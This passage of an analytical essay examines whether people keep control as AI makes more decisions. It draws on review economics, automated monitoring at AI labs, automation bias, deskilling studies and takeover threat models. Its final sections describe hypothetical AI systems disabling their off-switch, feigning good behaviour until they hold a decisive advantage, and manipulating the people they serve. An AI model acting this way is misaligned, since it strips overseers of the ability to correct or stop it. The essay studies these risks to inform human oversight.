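Suppose also that the firm earns 20 cents on each decision before it pays for review. With full review it loses $1.30 per decision, and any rival that checks only a sample can drive it out of business. A rival that cuts from 50 reviewers to 10 saves $9,600 a day, or about $3.5 million a year. That is only about 5% of what the firm earns, so competition puts much less pressure on firms to give up a decent sample than to give up full review.

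The sample is better for finding common mistakes than rare ones. If 1% of decisions share the same fault, 50 reviewers will see about 80 examples a day and should soon notice. But if one decision in 10,000 is seriously harmful, the agents make 100 such decisions a day, and the reviewers, checking at random, will see fewer than one of them on average.

At that rate, the firm spends $15,000 on human review for every harmful decision it catches. If missing one would cost the firm less than that, it saves money by dismissing its reviewers, even if the customer loses far more. A law that makes firms pay for the harm could therefore do more to preserve human review than an appeal to their sense of responsibility.

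Better screening would also make the reviewers much easier to justify. If software can pick out a group of decisions in which one in 100 is harmful, finding each harmful one costs $150 instead of $15,000. But the reviewers then see only the decisions that the software selects.

Anthropic already works roughly this way, on a larger scale. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's figures, the company's agents made more than a billion decisions in August 2026, or over 32 million a day. If each person reviewed 160 decisions a day, checking them all would take about 200,000 people. Instead, one automatic system checks actions before they happen and blocked about one in 47,000. Another reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks. Roughly the 50 most pressing of these go to a person.

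Many of those billion decisions were probably trivial, such as which file to open, and nobody needs to approve them. The company's control depends mainly on whether its software passes the right 50 to people and how well those people review them.

### What the stock market did

Financial firms faced this problem of speed decades ago. Traders used to shout orders across a trading floor, and either side could hesitate over a price that looked wrong. By 2010, programs that traded in thousandths of a second accounted for more than half of American share trading by most estimates. Firms competed so hard on speed that one company opened a cable between Chicago and New Jersey that year, for about $300 million, to save traders a few milliseconds. A person takes about a quarter of a second to react, so a trader who insisted on approving each order would have missed nearly every trade these programs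 made.

The danger became obvious in the flash crash of May 6, 2010. An investment firm set a program to sell about $4.1 billion of futures contracts at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. Other programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them to each other. This raised the volume, so the first program sold faster. In one 14-second stretch, high-speed traders exchanged 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more. The Dow Jones index was at one point down nearly 1,000 points on the day, or about 9%, and some shares in large companies sold for a penny.

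The selling program did what its owner had told it to do, much like Wiener's bottle factory. The owner could have stopped it, but the worst of the fall took only minutes. American regulators needed almost five months to publish an explanation, and it was not until 2015 that prosecutors charged a London trader with contributing to the crash by placing orders he never meant to fill.

An automatic rule helped to stop the fall by pausing trading on the futures exchange for five seconds, after which prices there steadied and began to recover. Regulators then extended the use of circuit breakers, rules that halt trading when prices move too far. They introduced pauses for individual shares and lowered the thresholds for the whole market, so a 7% fall in the S&P 500 index now stops trading for 15 minutes. This happened four times in March 2020.

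Circuit breakers gave people back some control without requiring them to approve individual trades again. People have time to choose the threshold in advance, and a machine applies it faster than any person could. The 15-minute pause then lets people find out what is going on before trading resumes. The rules can also misfire, as they did on August 24, 2015, when they halted trading nearly 1,300 times in hundreds of shares and funds. The halts made it harder for traders to work out what some of the funds were worth.

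Markets are unusually well suited to this kind of rule. Prices immediately signal that something is wrong, trades go through exchanges that can refuse them, and a short pause does little harm. An AI that screens job applicants might reject good candidates for years without producing any such signal. Circuit breakers also apply to every American stock exchange, so no exchange loses business to a rival by stopping. Amodei's call for AI developers to slow down together is likewise meant to keep any of them from losing ground to a rival, but they have no common regulator that could impose a slowdown on all of them, especially across national borders.

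### How much people delegated in 2026

AI companies have handed coding to AI faster than almost any other work. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its products and systems, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. According to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*, AI generated 75% of Google's new code in April 2026, up from 50% the previous fall, and engineers had to approve it.

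But writing code is mostly carrying out a plan, and the four jobs of control can pass to AI at different rates. In the 400,000 Claude Code sessions, people typically made most decisions about what to do, while Claude made most decisions about how to do it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar division. The company's researchers use agents throughout the day, but people set priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to release a system.

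Anthropic has tried to measure changes in how people and AI divide work. It sorted about 15,000 pieces of its own research and development work into types and rated each on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. In the levels between, AI assists, collaborates or leads. AI leads when it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led about 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and none of the work was fully autonomous.

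The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is the strongest evidence here that people are handing over planning as well as typing. A separate copy of Claude did the rating, though, and may have counted too much or too little as leading. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company would expect its figures to change if developers coordinated their pace, which fits the view that competition explains part of the rise.

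People are handing review to AI too. An automatic reviewer now reads proposed changes to Anthropic's code before they go in, and the company found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website. Anthropic expects people to become the bottleneck if they can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. A company facing this can slow down, hire more reviewers or review less, but slowing down would help its competitors.

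People delegate much less to AI outside software. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that programming accounts for nearly half of what agents do through Anthropic's service for developers, and that other industries have barely started using them. In August 2025, people who used Claude handed it whole tasks more often than they worked on tasks with it, but that later reversed. The share of conversations in which users left Claude to finish a task alone fell from 39% to 32%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*. Anthropic suspects that new features drew people into longer joint projects. Businesses that build Claude into their own systems delegate more than individual users do, and nearly eight in ten of their interactions are automated, according to eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study*.

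### Do organisations set the pace?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) reject one reading of these figures, which is that other industries will follow software within a few years. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and call it transformative, but argue that its effects on society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what AI can do. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but a new drug still has to go through clinical trials that take years.

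They also see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to verify and open-ended ones. When they had leading agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. Results from OpenAI's own tests are also uneven. Udinmwen reports that the company's agents completed without help 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (running trained models).

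In their earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that in fields where mistakes can kill, adoption trails invention by decades. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed about two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it. Failures like that make hospitals slow to trust new tools, even capable ones.

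The objection is convincing for hospitals, and the small amount of agent activity outside software supports it. It is less convincing for the AI companies, which are also organisations but reorganised their work within months. Programmers could learn quickly how far to trust AI because they can test a program in minutes and usually undo a bad change, while hospitals can't test treatments as quickly or undo them as easily.

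Kapoor and colleagues also claim that adoption will be slow. That would give regulators valuable time to design something like circuit breakers for other industries, but a firm could still hand its decisions to AI over 30 years. Some of the delays they describe exist because a person has to check something, and competition gives firms a reason to remove those checks. Kapoor and colleagues want to remove some delays themselves by making drug testing faster, but they would do so by reforming institutions, and people can still decide whether to approve a drug after a faster trial.

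The disagreement is about whether organisations that keep people in charge of decisions can survive competition from those that don't. Evidence from the software industry can't settle this, because software mistakes are unusually easy to find and fix. Lending would be a better test. If banks that have people review more of their AI's decisions keep their customers and profits over several years, then organisations can choose how quickly to hand decisions to AI. If those banks shrink while the others grow, the pressures that Kulveit and colleagues describe are stronger than organisations' habits, at least where the law lets a bank make its customers bear the cost of its mistakes.

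## Does a person who approves an AI's decisions still control them?

Suppose a bank's AI proposes loans and an employee approves or refuses each one. The employee has the authority to stop a bad loan, but controls the bank's lending only if they would use that authority. If they approve every loan, good or bad, the bank lends the same money to the same people as it would without them.

A reviewer with too many loans to check will miss some bad ones. Even a reviewer with plenty of time might have lost the skill to recognise a bad loan, or might trust the AI too much to look for one.

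### The ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this position in 1983. Her paper *Ironies of Automation* examined factories and aircraft in which a computer handled normal conditions and a person took over when something went wrong. Designers often automated a job because they thought human operators were unreliable, but they left the operators the tasks they didn't know how to automate, which usually included emergencies.

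Operators who only watch get little practice for emergencies. An experienced operator can bring a chemical process to a new level with very few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. Skills fade without use, so after years of watching, the expert may perform like the beginner. Operators also take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual.

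Operators also need to know what the process is doing. Bainbridge notes that operators who ran a plant by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant's condition, but an operator responding to a sudden alarm has no time to do this.

The crash of Air France Flight 447 shows that the right to take over from a machine may be of little use without practice. On June 1, 2009, ice blocked the plane's speed sensors over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude, at night, with unreliable speed readings. They pulled the nose up until the plane stalled, and it hit the ocean less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. French investigators recommended more training in flying by hand at high altitude. The crash doesn't show that autopilots are a mistake, since flying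 has become much safer over the decades in which airlines automated it.

According to Bainbridge, even a highly motivated person can't watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens on it. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Some managers make operators write down readings to keep them alert, though people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

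Bainbridge's most serious irony is that a company installs a computer because it decides better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check its decisions. Bainbridge calls this checking "an impossible task". The operator can't follow the calculation at the computer's speed, so they can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. And if the company bought the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear why that judgement should prevail when the operator and the computer disagree.

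A reviewer doesn't always have to be a better judge than an AI to catch its mistakes. For example, a bank reviewer may catch a bad loan because they know that the applicant's employer closed yesterday and the AI does not. Catching mistakes is harder when the AI has all the information the reviewer has and uses it better.

Bainbridge suggests that operators run the process by hand for a short time in every shift, or practise on a simulator. She also suggests that engineers make automatic systems fail obviously, and have computers decide by methods and at a pace that people can follow, even if this is less efficient. All of these remedies cost money, and the most reliable systems may need the most operator training because they so rarely go wrong. Training also can't prepare operators for a fault that nobody has thought of.

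### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it properly, even when there is evidence against it. Researchers first studied it in aviation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how it can affect radiologists. The least experienced read 79.7% of breast scans correctly when the AI's suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

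Bad AI advice can also be worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made them much more likely to decide correctly, while wrong advice made them less accurate than they were on their own.

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested members of the general public on puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In a classic puzzle of this type, five machines make five parts in five minutes, and people have to work out how long 100 machines need to make 100 parts. Many say 100 minutes, but the answer is five. The researchers let participants consult a chatbot they had altered to give wrong answers about half the time.

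Shaw and Nave use the term *cognitive surrender* for adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny, in place of one's own intuition and reasoning. In one of their three experiments, people consulted a chatbot on about half of the problems and accepted 93% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones, according to The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’*. *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds* reports that across all three experiments, which had 1,372 participants, people accepted wrong answers 73.2% of the time and overruled them 19.7% of the time.

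People accepted the AI's answer 93% of the time when it was right and 80% of the time when it was wrong, a difference of only 13 percentage points. That difference matters more for control than either figure alone, because if people accepted right and wrong answers equally often, their approval would be no evidence that an answer was right.

These people had reason to trust the chatbot, since ordinary chatbots don't get half of such puzzles wrong. The researchers may have exploited a sensible habit of accepting a chatbot's answers. But a bank reviewer who has seen 500 good recommendations in a row would have a similar reason to trust the next one, even though it could be a fraud.

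*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people with AI advice were less willing to admit ignorance, even when the advice was wrong and the researchers paid them for accuracy. Some leading models also guess when they don't know a fact, so a model's guess could replace a person's "I don't know".

Some people are easier to mislead than others. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people who scored higher on a questionnaire about susceptibility to persuasion changed their minds more readily after a conversation about puzzles. The clearest link was with a low "need for cognition", which roughly means not enjoying hard thinking. The overall pattern appeared in all three experiments that used the questionnaire, but it was statistically clear only in the third and in the combined data. An employer could choose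 reviewers partly on this basis, but they would still need to know about loans.

### When a person makes the AI worse

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It compares them using Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by how much scores typically vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

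| Comparison | Hedges' *g* |
|---|---|
| Pair against the person alone | +0.64 |
| Pair against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, for decisions between fixed options | −0.27 |
| The same, for creating content | +0.19 |
| The same, where the person was better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than the person | −0.54 |

AI helped people, but on average, a person and an AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Working together led to a loss on tasks that involved making decisions and a gain on tasks that involved creating content. The gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. In more than 95% of the systems, the person, like the bank reviewer, made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. Showing people the AI's explanations or confidence level made no significant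 difference on average.

In one task, spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, but the pair only 69%. In another, identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the pair 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI.

A simple formula shows why this gets harder as AI improves. If *a* is the AI's accuracy, *f* is the share of its right answers that a person spoils, and *c* is the share of its wrong answers that the person corrects, then the pair's accuracy is

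*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*c*.

A reviewer and an AI together are more accurate than the AI alone only if *c*/*f* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*), where *c* is the share of the AI's mistakes that the reviewer corrects, *f* is the share of its right answers that the reviewer spoils, and *a* is the share of answers the AI gets right. A hypothetical reviewer who corrects 40% of the AI's mistakes and spoils 5% of its right answers is eight times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one.

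| AI's accuracy | Pair's accuracy | Value of *c*/*f* needed to beat the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 73% | 80.2% | 2.7 |
| 90% | 89.5% | 9 |
| 99% | 94.5% | 99 |

The reviewer is equally good in every row, but their effect goes from adding 7 points to subtracting 4.5. In practice, *c* may also fall, because a better AI's mistakes are often harder to see.

However, accuracy doesn't measure how much control a reviewer has. A reviewer who approves everything would match the AI's 99% but control nothing. By contrast, the reviewer in the last row corrects 40% of the AI's mistakes. Out of 10,000 decisions, they fix 40 bad ones but wrongly overturn 495 good ones. A bank should still want this reviewer if each of the AI's mistakes costs more than about 12 times as much as one of the reviewer's. That is plausible if the AI sometimes approves a large fraud and the reviewer mostly turns away good customers.

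Later work is more hopeful about human–AI pairs. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the same studies and found that most gave people little opportunity to learn, such as feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. Pairs seemed to do better when people received this feedback. Explanations were associated with better results when people also got feedback, and with worse results when they didn't. These comparisons are between different studies, so other differences between them might explain the results. But it makes sense that people can't learn when to trust an AI if they never find out when it was wrong.

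Some recent medical trials also found that people improved the results. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students with an AI diagnosed more accurately than either students alone or the AI alone. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of the AI's responses. They caught most of them, and the cardiologists and AI together made fewer errors overall. But *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes an earlier trial in which GPT-4 did well alone but didn't significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning.

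Groups may do better still if their members make different mistakes, which is also why a second, different auditor is useful to shareholders. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 written cases, in which mixed groups of people and AI models beat groups of only one kind. But contributing a separate diagnosis is a different job from approving the AI's, and a person who sees the AI's answer first may no longer judge the case independently.

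### Doctors with the AI switched off

*Deskilling* means losing a skill by leaving the work to a machine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor looks.

Four Polish clinics introduced this AI in late 2021 and switched it on or off depending on the date. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had an average of almost 28 years' experience, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies before and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of about a fifth.

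Patients in the later period were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it. Adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, hardly changed.

Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that other differences between the patients may remain and that the study didn't report how long doctors spent looking. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warns against concluding that AI alone caused the fall. The clinics may simply have been busier, and tired or hurried doctors could have missed more. The study includes 795 colonoscopies from before the AI arrived and 1,382 from afterwards, including those done with AI, even though it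 leaves out the first 100 at each clinic.

A Norwegian trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped using it. It found no lasting drop in how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

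| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only statistically significant change was the inexperienced doctors' improvement while using AI. Some of them did few colonoscopies in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest change. The results make a lasting fall as large as the Polish one unlikely for the experienced doctors.

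The two studies may both be right, because the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI altogether, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may disappear once doctors stop using AI. That would help a hospital whose software fails for a month, but people who check an AI every day could remain less skilled for as long as they do the job.

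Three months also seems too short for doctors with decades of experience to forget how to recognise an adenoma, especially since they did almost half of their later colonoscopies without AI. If AI was the cause, it more likely changed how they searched the screen. An earlier experiment found that doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when AI was marking polyps. If doctors' search habits did change, Bainbridge's remedy of regular practice by hand might not be enough, and they might also need reminders to search the whole screen.

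### Breast screening in Sweden

The best evidence for pairing people with AI comes from a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on about 106,000 women randomly assigned to screening with AI or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read each scan. Radiologists found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. The higher detection rate did not come with more false alarms, since 98.5% of women without cancer correctly got the all-clear in both groups. The AI also cut radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

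Screening counts as having missed a cancer if doctors diagnose it within about two years of a clear scan. It missed 82 cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other, a difference that could be due to chance. Together with the detection rates, these figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it. Screening with AI therefore found about 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer were diagnosed afterwards. Some of the extra cancers might have taken more than two years to cause symptoms, and a few might never have caused any. The result is still clearly favourable, and *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports similar gains from Denmark and Germany.

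Several features of the task may explain why these radiologists did better than the pairs in most of the laboratory studies. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, an earlier report on the trial by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes the procedure. Software scored each scan from 1 to 10 for risk. Scans that scored 10, about a tenth of the total, went to two radiologists, and the rest went to one. The software could also mark suspicious spots on the riskier scans, but radiologists first read each scan without the marks. They had therefore formed an opinion of the image before they saw the marks, though they knew its risk score.

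The 16 radiologists were also well practised: 14 had more than five years' experience in breast imaging, and 12 read at least 5,000 scans a year. Biopsies eventually show whether a suspicion was right, so radiologists can find out when the AI misled them, which people in most of the laboratory studies could not do. The software also had a separate job, which was to sort scans and point out places to look again. In many of the laboratory studies, the person and the AI each made the whole decision.

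But some of the benefit may have come from deferring to the AI. Radiologists in the trial were supposed to call back women whose scans were in the riskiest 1% unless the alarm was obviously false, so the AI's view normally prevailed for those scans. The trial tested the whole procedure, so it can't show which feature mattered most.

Before each session in the trial, a radiologist rolled a die to decide whether to read scans with or without AI, so the same people did both. If using AI made them worse at reading without it, the trial would exaggerate the AI's benefit. The Polish study makes this concern more relevant. There is no evidence that the radiologists got worse, but the trial had no earlier period for comparison.

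The radiologists still made the decision about each woman, but the software decided how many radiologists would look at her scan. Hospital managers could change that rule, so they kept control of the system as a whole. They may come under pressure to rely on the software more. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes another trial in which AI alone found about as many cancers as two radiologists. If AI alone becomes clearly more accurate than a radiologist using AI, accuracy will no longer be a reason to keep the radiologist.

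### What happened in chess

In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's Deep Blue, the world chess champion Garry Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in which both players could consult a computer. Kasparov had recently beaten Topalov 4–0 in rapid games without computers, but this match ended 3–3. The computers had removed much of Kasparov's advantage in calculation.

In 2005, an online chess tournament allowed any mixture of people and computers. Teams that combined the two beat even the strongest computers playing alone. The winners, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, were American amateurs who used three ordinary computers and beat grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov later credited their skill in making the programs examine a position deeply and in judging when to prefer one program's advice to another's.

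People still seemed to help computers play chess better in 2014. Kevin Kelly reported in *Wired* that at a tournament that year, human–computer teams won 53 games and computers alone won 42. He considered a team of people and several programs the best chess player in the world.

This probably stopped being true in the following few years, though it is hard to say exactly when because major tournaments of this kind became rare. In 2017, DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, one of the strongest programs of the day, AlphaZero won 155 games and lost six. Stockfish added a neural network in 2020. Players in correspondence chess may still consult computers and take days over a move, but more than nine in ten games at the top level now end in draws. Players can still choose openings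 and decide which lines the computer should examine, but these choices rarely win a game.

The human contribution faded because programs lost the weaknesses that people knew how to correct. Early programs calculated well but could misjudge slow, strategic positions, where a good player could see that the program was wrong. As programs improved, their mistakes became rarer and harder to recognise, but people still overruled some good moves. Choosing between programs also mattered less once one program was better than the others at almost everything.

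Other work may not develop as chess did. A chess program has complete information about the board, but a bank's AI may have no record that an employer has just closed. Chess also has a fixed, agreed goal, and human judgement may remain useful for longer where people disagree about the goal.

People have also kept control of chess itself. Its governing bodies forbid computer help in ordinary tournaments, and millions of fans still prefer to watch people play. This works because the fans care who makes the moves. Few borrowers care whether a person or a program approved their loan, so a bank that insisted on human judgement even when it was less accurate would get less support from its customers than the governing bodies get from chess fans.

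### People who ask an AI what to do

Winning is the agreed measure of success in chess. Someone who asks an AI whether to leave their partner has no such measure, and a good answer depends on what that person values. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (*Who's in Charge?*, 2026) looked for signs that people were losing their own judgement in conversations like this. Two of the four authors also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, and two are from Anthropic, which makes the assistant they studied.

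They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. In their example about clearing a forest, an AI might convince a person that the forest is scrubland, pressure them into putting economic needs first, or draft a public comment for them that doesn't express what they think.

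Situational disempowerment differs from losing cognitive control. Someone who lets an AI make every decision, and happens to get exactly what they would have wanted, is not situationally disempowered, but they no longer use their own judgement to choose plans. Sharma and colleagues also say that deskilling is not necessarily disempowering, as with people who rely on GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars. That is reasonable for one traveller on one trip, but the US Naval Academy had reason to worry about what would happen if the satellites failed. The study therefore measures something narrower than loss of control, and could find little disempowerment even if people delegated a great deal.

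The sample was 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. One AI model removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. The ratings mostly concern the *potential* for disempowerment, because a transcript seldom reveals a person's true values. The potential is severe, for example, if the AI confirms a delusion or a user hands over many decisions across different parts of life.

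Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort someone's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues calculate that at 100 million conversations a day, that rate would mean about 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

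In some conversations, people asked the AI for the exact words to send to a romantic partner, sent them, and came back for the next message. The AI sometimes supplied emojis and told them how many hours to wait before replying. Others asked whether they were in the wrong and accepted the AI's verdict that a partner was "toxic". The AI agreed too strongly with something the person already believed more often than it invented facts, which it rarely did.

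A smaller number of cases showed evidence of actual harm. In about 0.048% of conversations, a person seemed to have adopted a false belief, and in about 0.018%, they seemed to have acted against their values. Some people who had sent messages the AI wrote later said "it wasn't me". These rates are probably too low, because people who regret following advice may never return to say so.

The AI's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. The researchers saw only single conversations, so they couldn't see how a person used Claude over months. They studied only Claude, and other assistants and their users may differ.

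The researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential became more common over the year, even within the riskiest subjects. They can't say why, but people may have grown more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. They rated conversations lower when they had acted on the AI's advice and regretted it. But people who seemed to have adopted a false belief rated their conversations above average, probably because most of them still believed it.

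## How do writers on AI risk describe the loss of control?

Writers on AI risk worry mainly about losses of control that would affect everybody and that nobody could undo. By contrast, someone who regrets sending a partner an AI-written message can write the next one alone. These writers disagree about who or what would take control, whether AI would have to seek power, how fast people would lose control, and whether they could get it back.

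### Butler's letter and Turing's broadcast

On June 13, 1863, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by Samuel Butler, a young English sheep farmer writing as "Cellarius". Butler applied Darwin's theory, published less than four years earlier in *On the Origin of Species*, to machinery. He argued that watches had descended from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century, and that people did the selecting by keeping the machines that served them best. He wrote that people were also giving machines more power to regulate themselves, and that this power would one day do for machines what intellect had done for people. Humans would then be to machines "what the horse and the dog are to man".

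Butler describes machines gaining control without seizing it. They treat people kindly because they need people to build, feed and repair them, and people cooperate because they want better machines. Butler thought the process had already begun, since more men every day spent their lives tending machines. He ends the letter by calling for the destruction of every machine, and adds that if this is impossible, people are already enslaved.

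Butler was at least half joking, but later writers ask the same question in earnest, whether people could still stop using machines. Being unable to stop is, by itself, weak evidence that people have lost control to the machines. Britain in 1863 couldn't have given up wheat either, and wheat didn't control anyone. Depending on something removes a choice without giving that choice to anyone else. Dependence threatens control more directly when the thing people can't do without also makes decisions, which steam engines did not.

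In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk to a BBC radio discussion programme, Turing (1951) expected machines to outstrip "our feeble powers" soon after they began to think, because they wouldn't die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He expected them to then take control in the way Samuel Butler described in his 1872 novel *Erewhon*.

Turing didn't explain how cleverer machines would take control. He may not have meant the prediction entirely literally. *Irony with a Point*, a scholarly article that quotes the passage, treats it as irony with a serious purpose. Turing also predicted that intellectuals who feared for their jobs would have plenty to do "trying to understand what the machines were trying to say".

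### Sudden takeover

Nick Bostrom and a fellow philosopher, Joseph Carlsmith, have tried to supply the missing steps. Bales summarises their argument roughly as follows:

1. AI systems come to outperform people in many fields, run in large numbers, and work inside companies and armies.
2. Some of these systems choose their actions because the actions promote a goal.
3. Power, meaning whatever helps with a wide range of goals, is useful for nearly any goal, so these systems try to get it.
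4. Developers don't know how to make sure that the systems' goals include respect for people.
5. The systems may therefore seize power and use it in ways that harm people.

A system with the goal of delivering as many parcels as possible would deliver none after a supervisor switched it off. It would therefore have a reason to disable the switch, even if it felt no hatred or fear of death.

The takeover could be sudden because a system seeking power would have a reason to behave well until its lead was too large for anyone to stop it. Bostrom calls such a lead a "decisive strategic advantage". In that case, a long record of good behaviour would be poor evidence of safety, and people couldn't reverse the takeover because the system would prevent them.

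Each step in this argument could be wrong. In 2021 Carlsmith multiplied his probabilities for six conditions of this kind and got about a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070. He later raised that estimate to more than 10%. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has called the idea that AI threatens human existence "preposterously ridiculous". Bales takes the argument seriously but guesses that AI won't seek power without limit, partly because people will act to reduce the risk.

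### A whimper and a bang

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, also doubted that control would end this way. His *What failure looks like* (2019) describes two other scenarios.

In the slow story, AI becomes very good at goals that people can measure quickly, because it can try a huge number of strategies and keep the ones that work. It improves much less at goals that are hard to measure. Suppose 1,000 crimes lead to 600 reports. The police can cut the reports to 400 either by preventing a third of the crimes or by making victims a third less likely to report them. If they are judged by the number of reports, they do equally well either way.

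People would notice some of these failures and choose better measures. But as the economy and government grew more complex, AI would take over that job too, and people would have trained that AI on something measurable as well. Investors would still own shares, for example, but their AI advisers might manipulate them into thinking that their money was changing the world. Countries that slowed down would fall behind. Christiano calls this scenario "going out with a whimper", and in it there might never be a moment when everybody agreed that things had gone wrong.

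The "bang" comes from systems that seek influence. Training searches through a very large number of possible behaviours and keeps those that score well. A system that wanted influence would also score well, because good scores lead people to use it more. Giving more responsibility to systems that seemed nice would reward them for seeming nice. Christiano did not know how often training would produce systems that seek influence. One reason for hope was that training changes a system gradually, so it might learn to do roughly what people want before it could deceive anyone.

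In this story, a war or a cyberattack makes some automated systems fail. Their failure makes conditions more unusual for the remaining systems, which then fail too. By then people depend on the systems too much to recover. People could also lose control without visible destruction. Military leaders might give an order and find that their automated forces don't carry it out.

A reader objected in a comment under the post that such mild phrasing hides the violence. If the only effective armies are robotic by then, AI systems with the wrong goals would control them, and people couldn't fight back. If so, the slow story differs from one of armed takeover partly because it ends before the violence.

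In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Christiano imagined people delegating work to 100 billion AI employees. He argued that people couldn't reverse this because they would have no other way to get the work done and the AI employees could stop them.

### Christiano's warning in November 2026

By November 2026, Christiano had joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and was warning of a "high risk" of AI takeover within three years. In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) quotes Christiano's definition of a takeover from the Hinton Lectures: AI systems pursuing goals "call the shots", and Donald Trump could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military.

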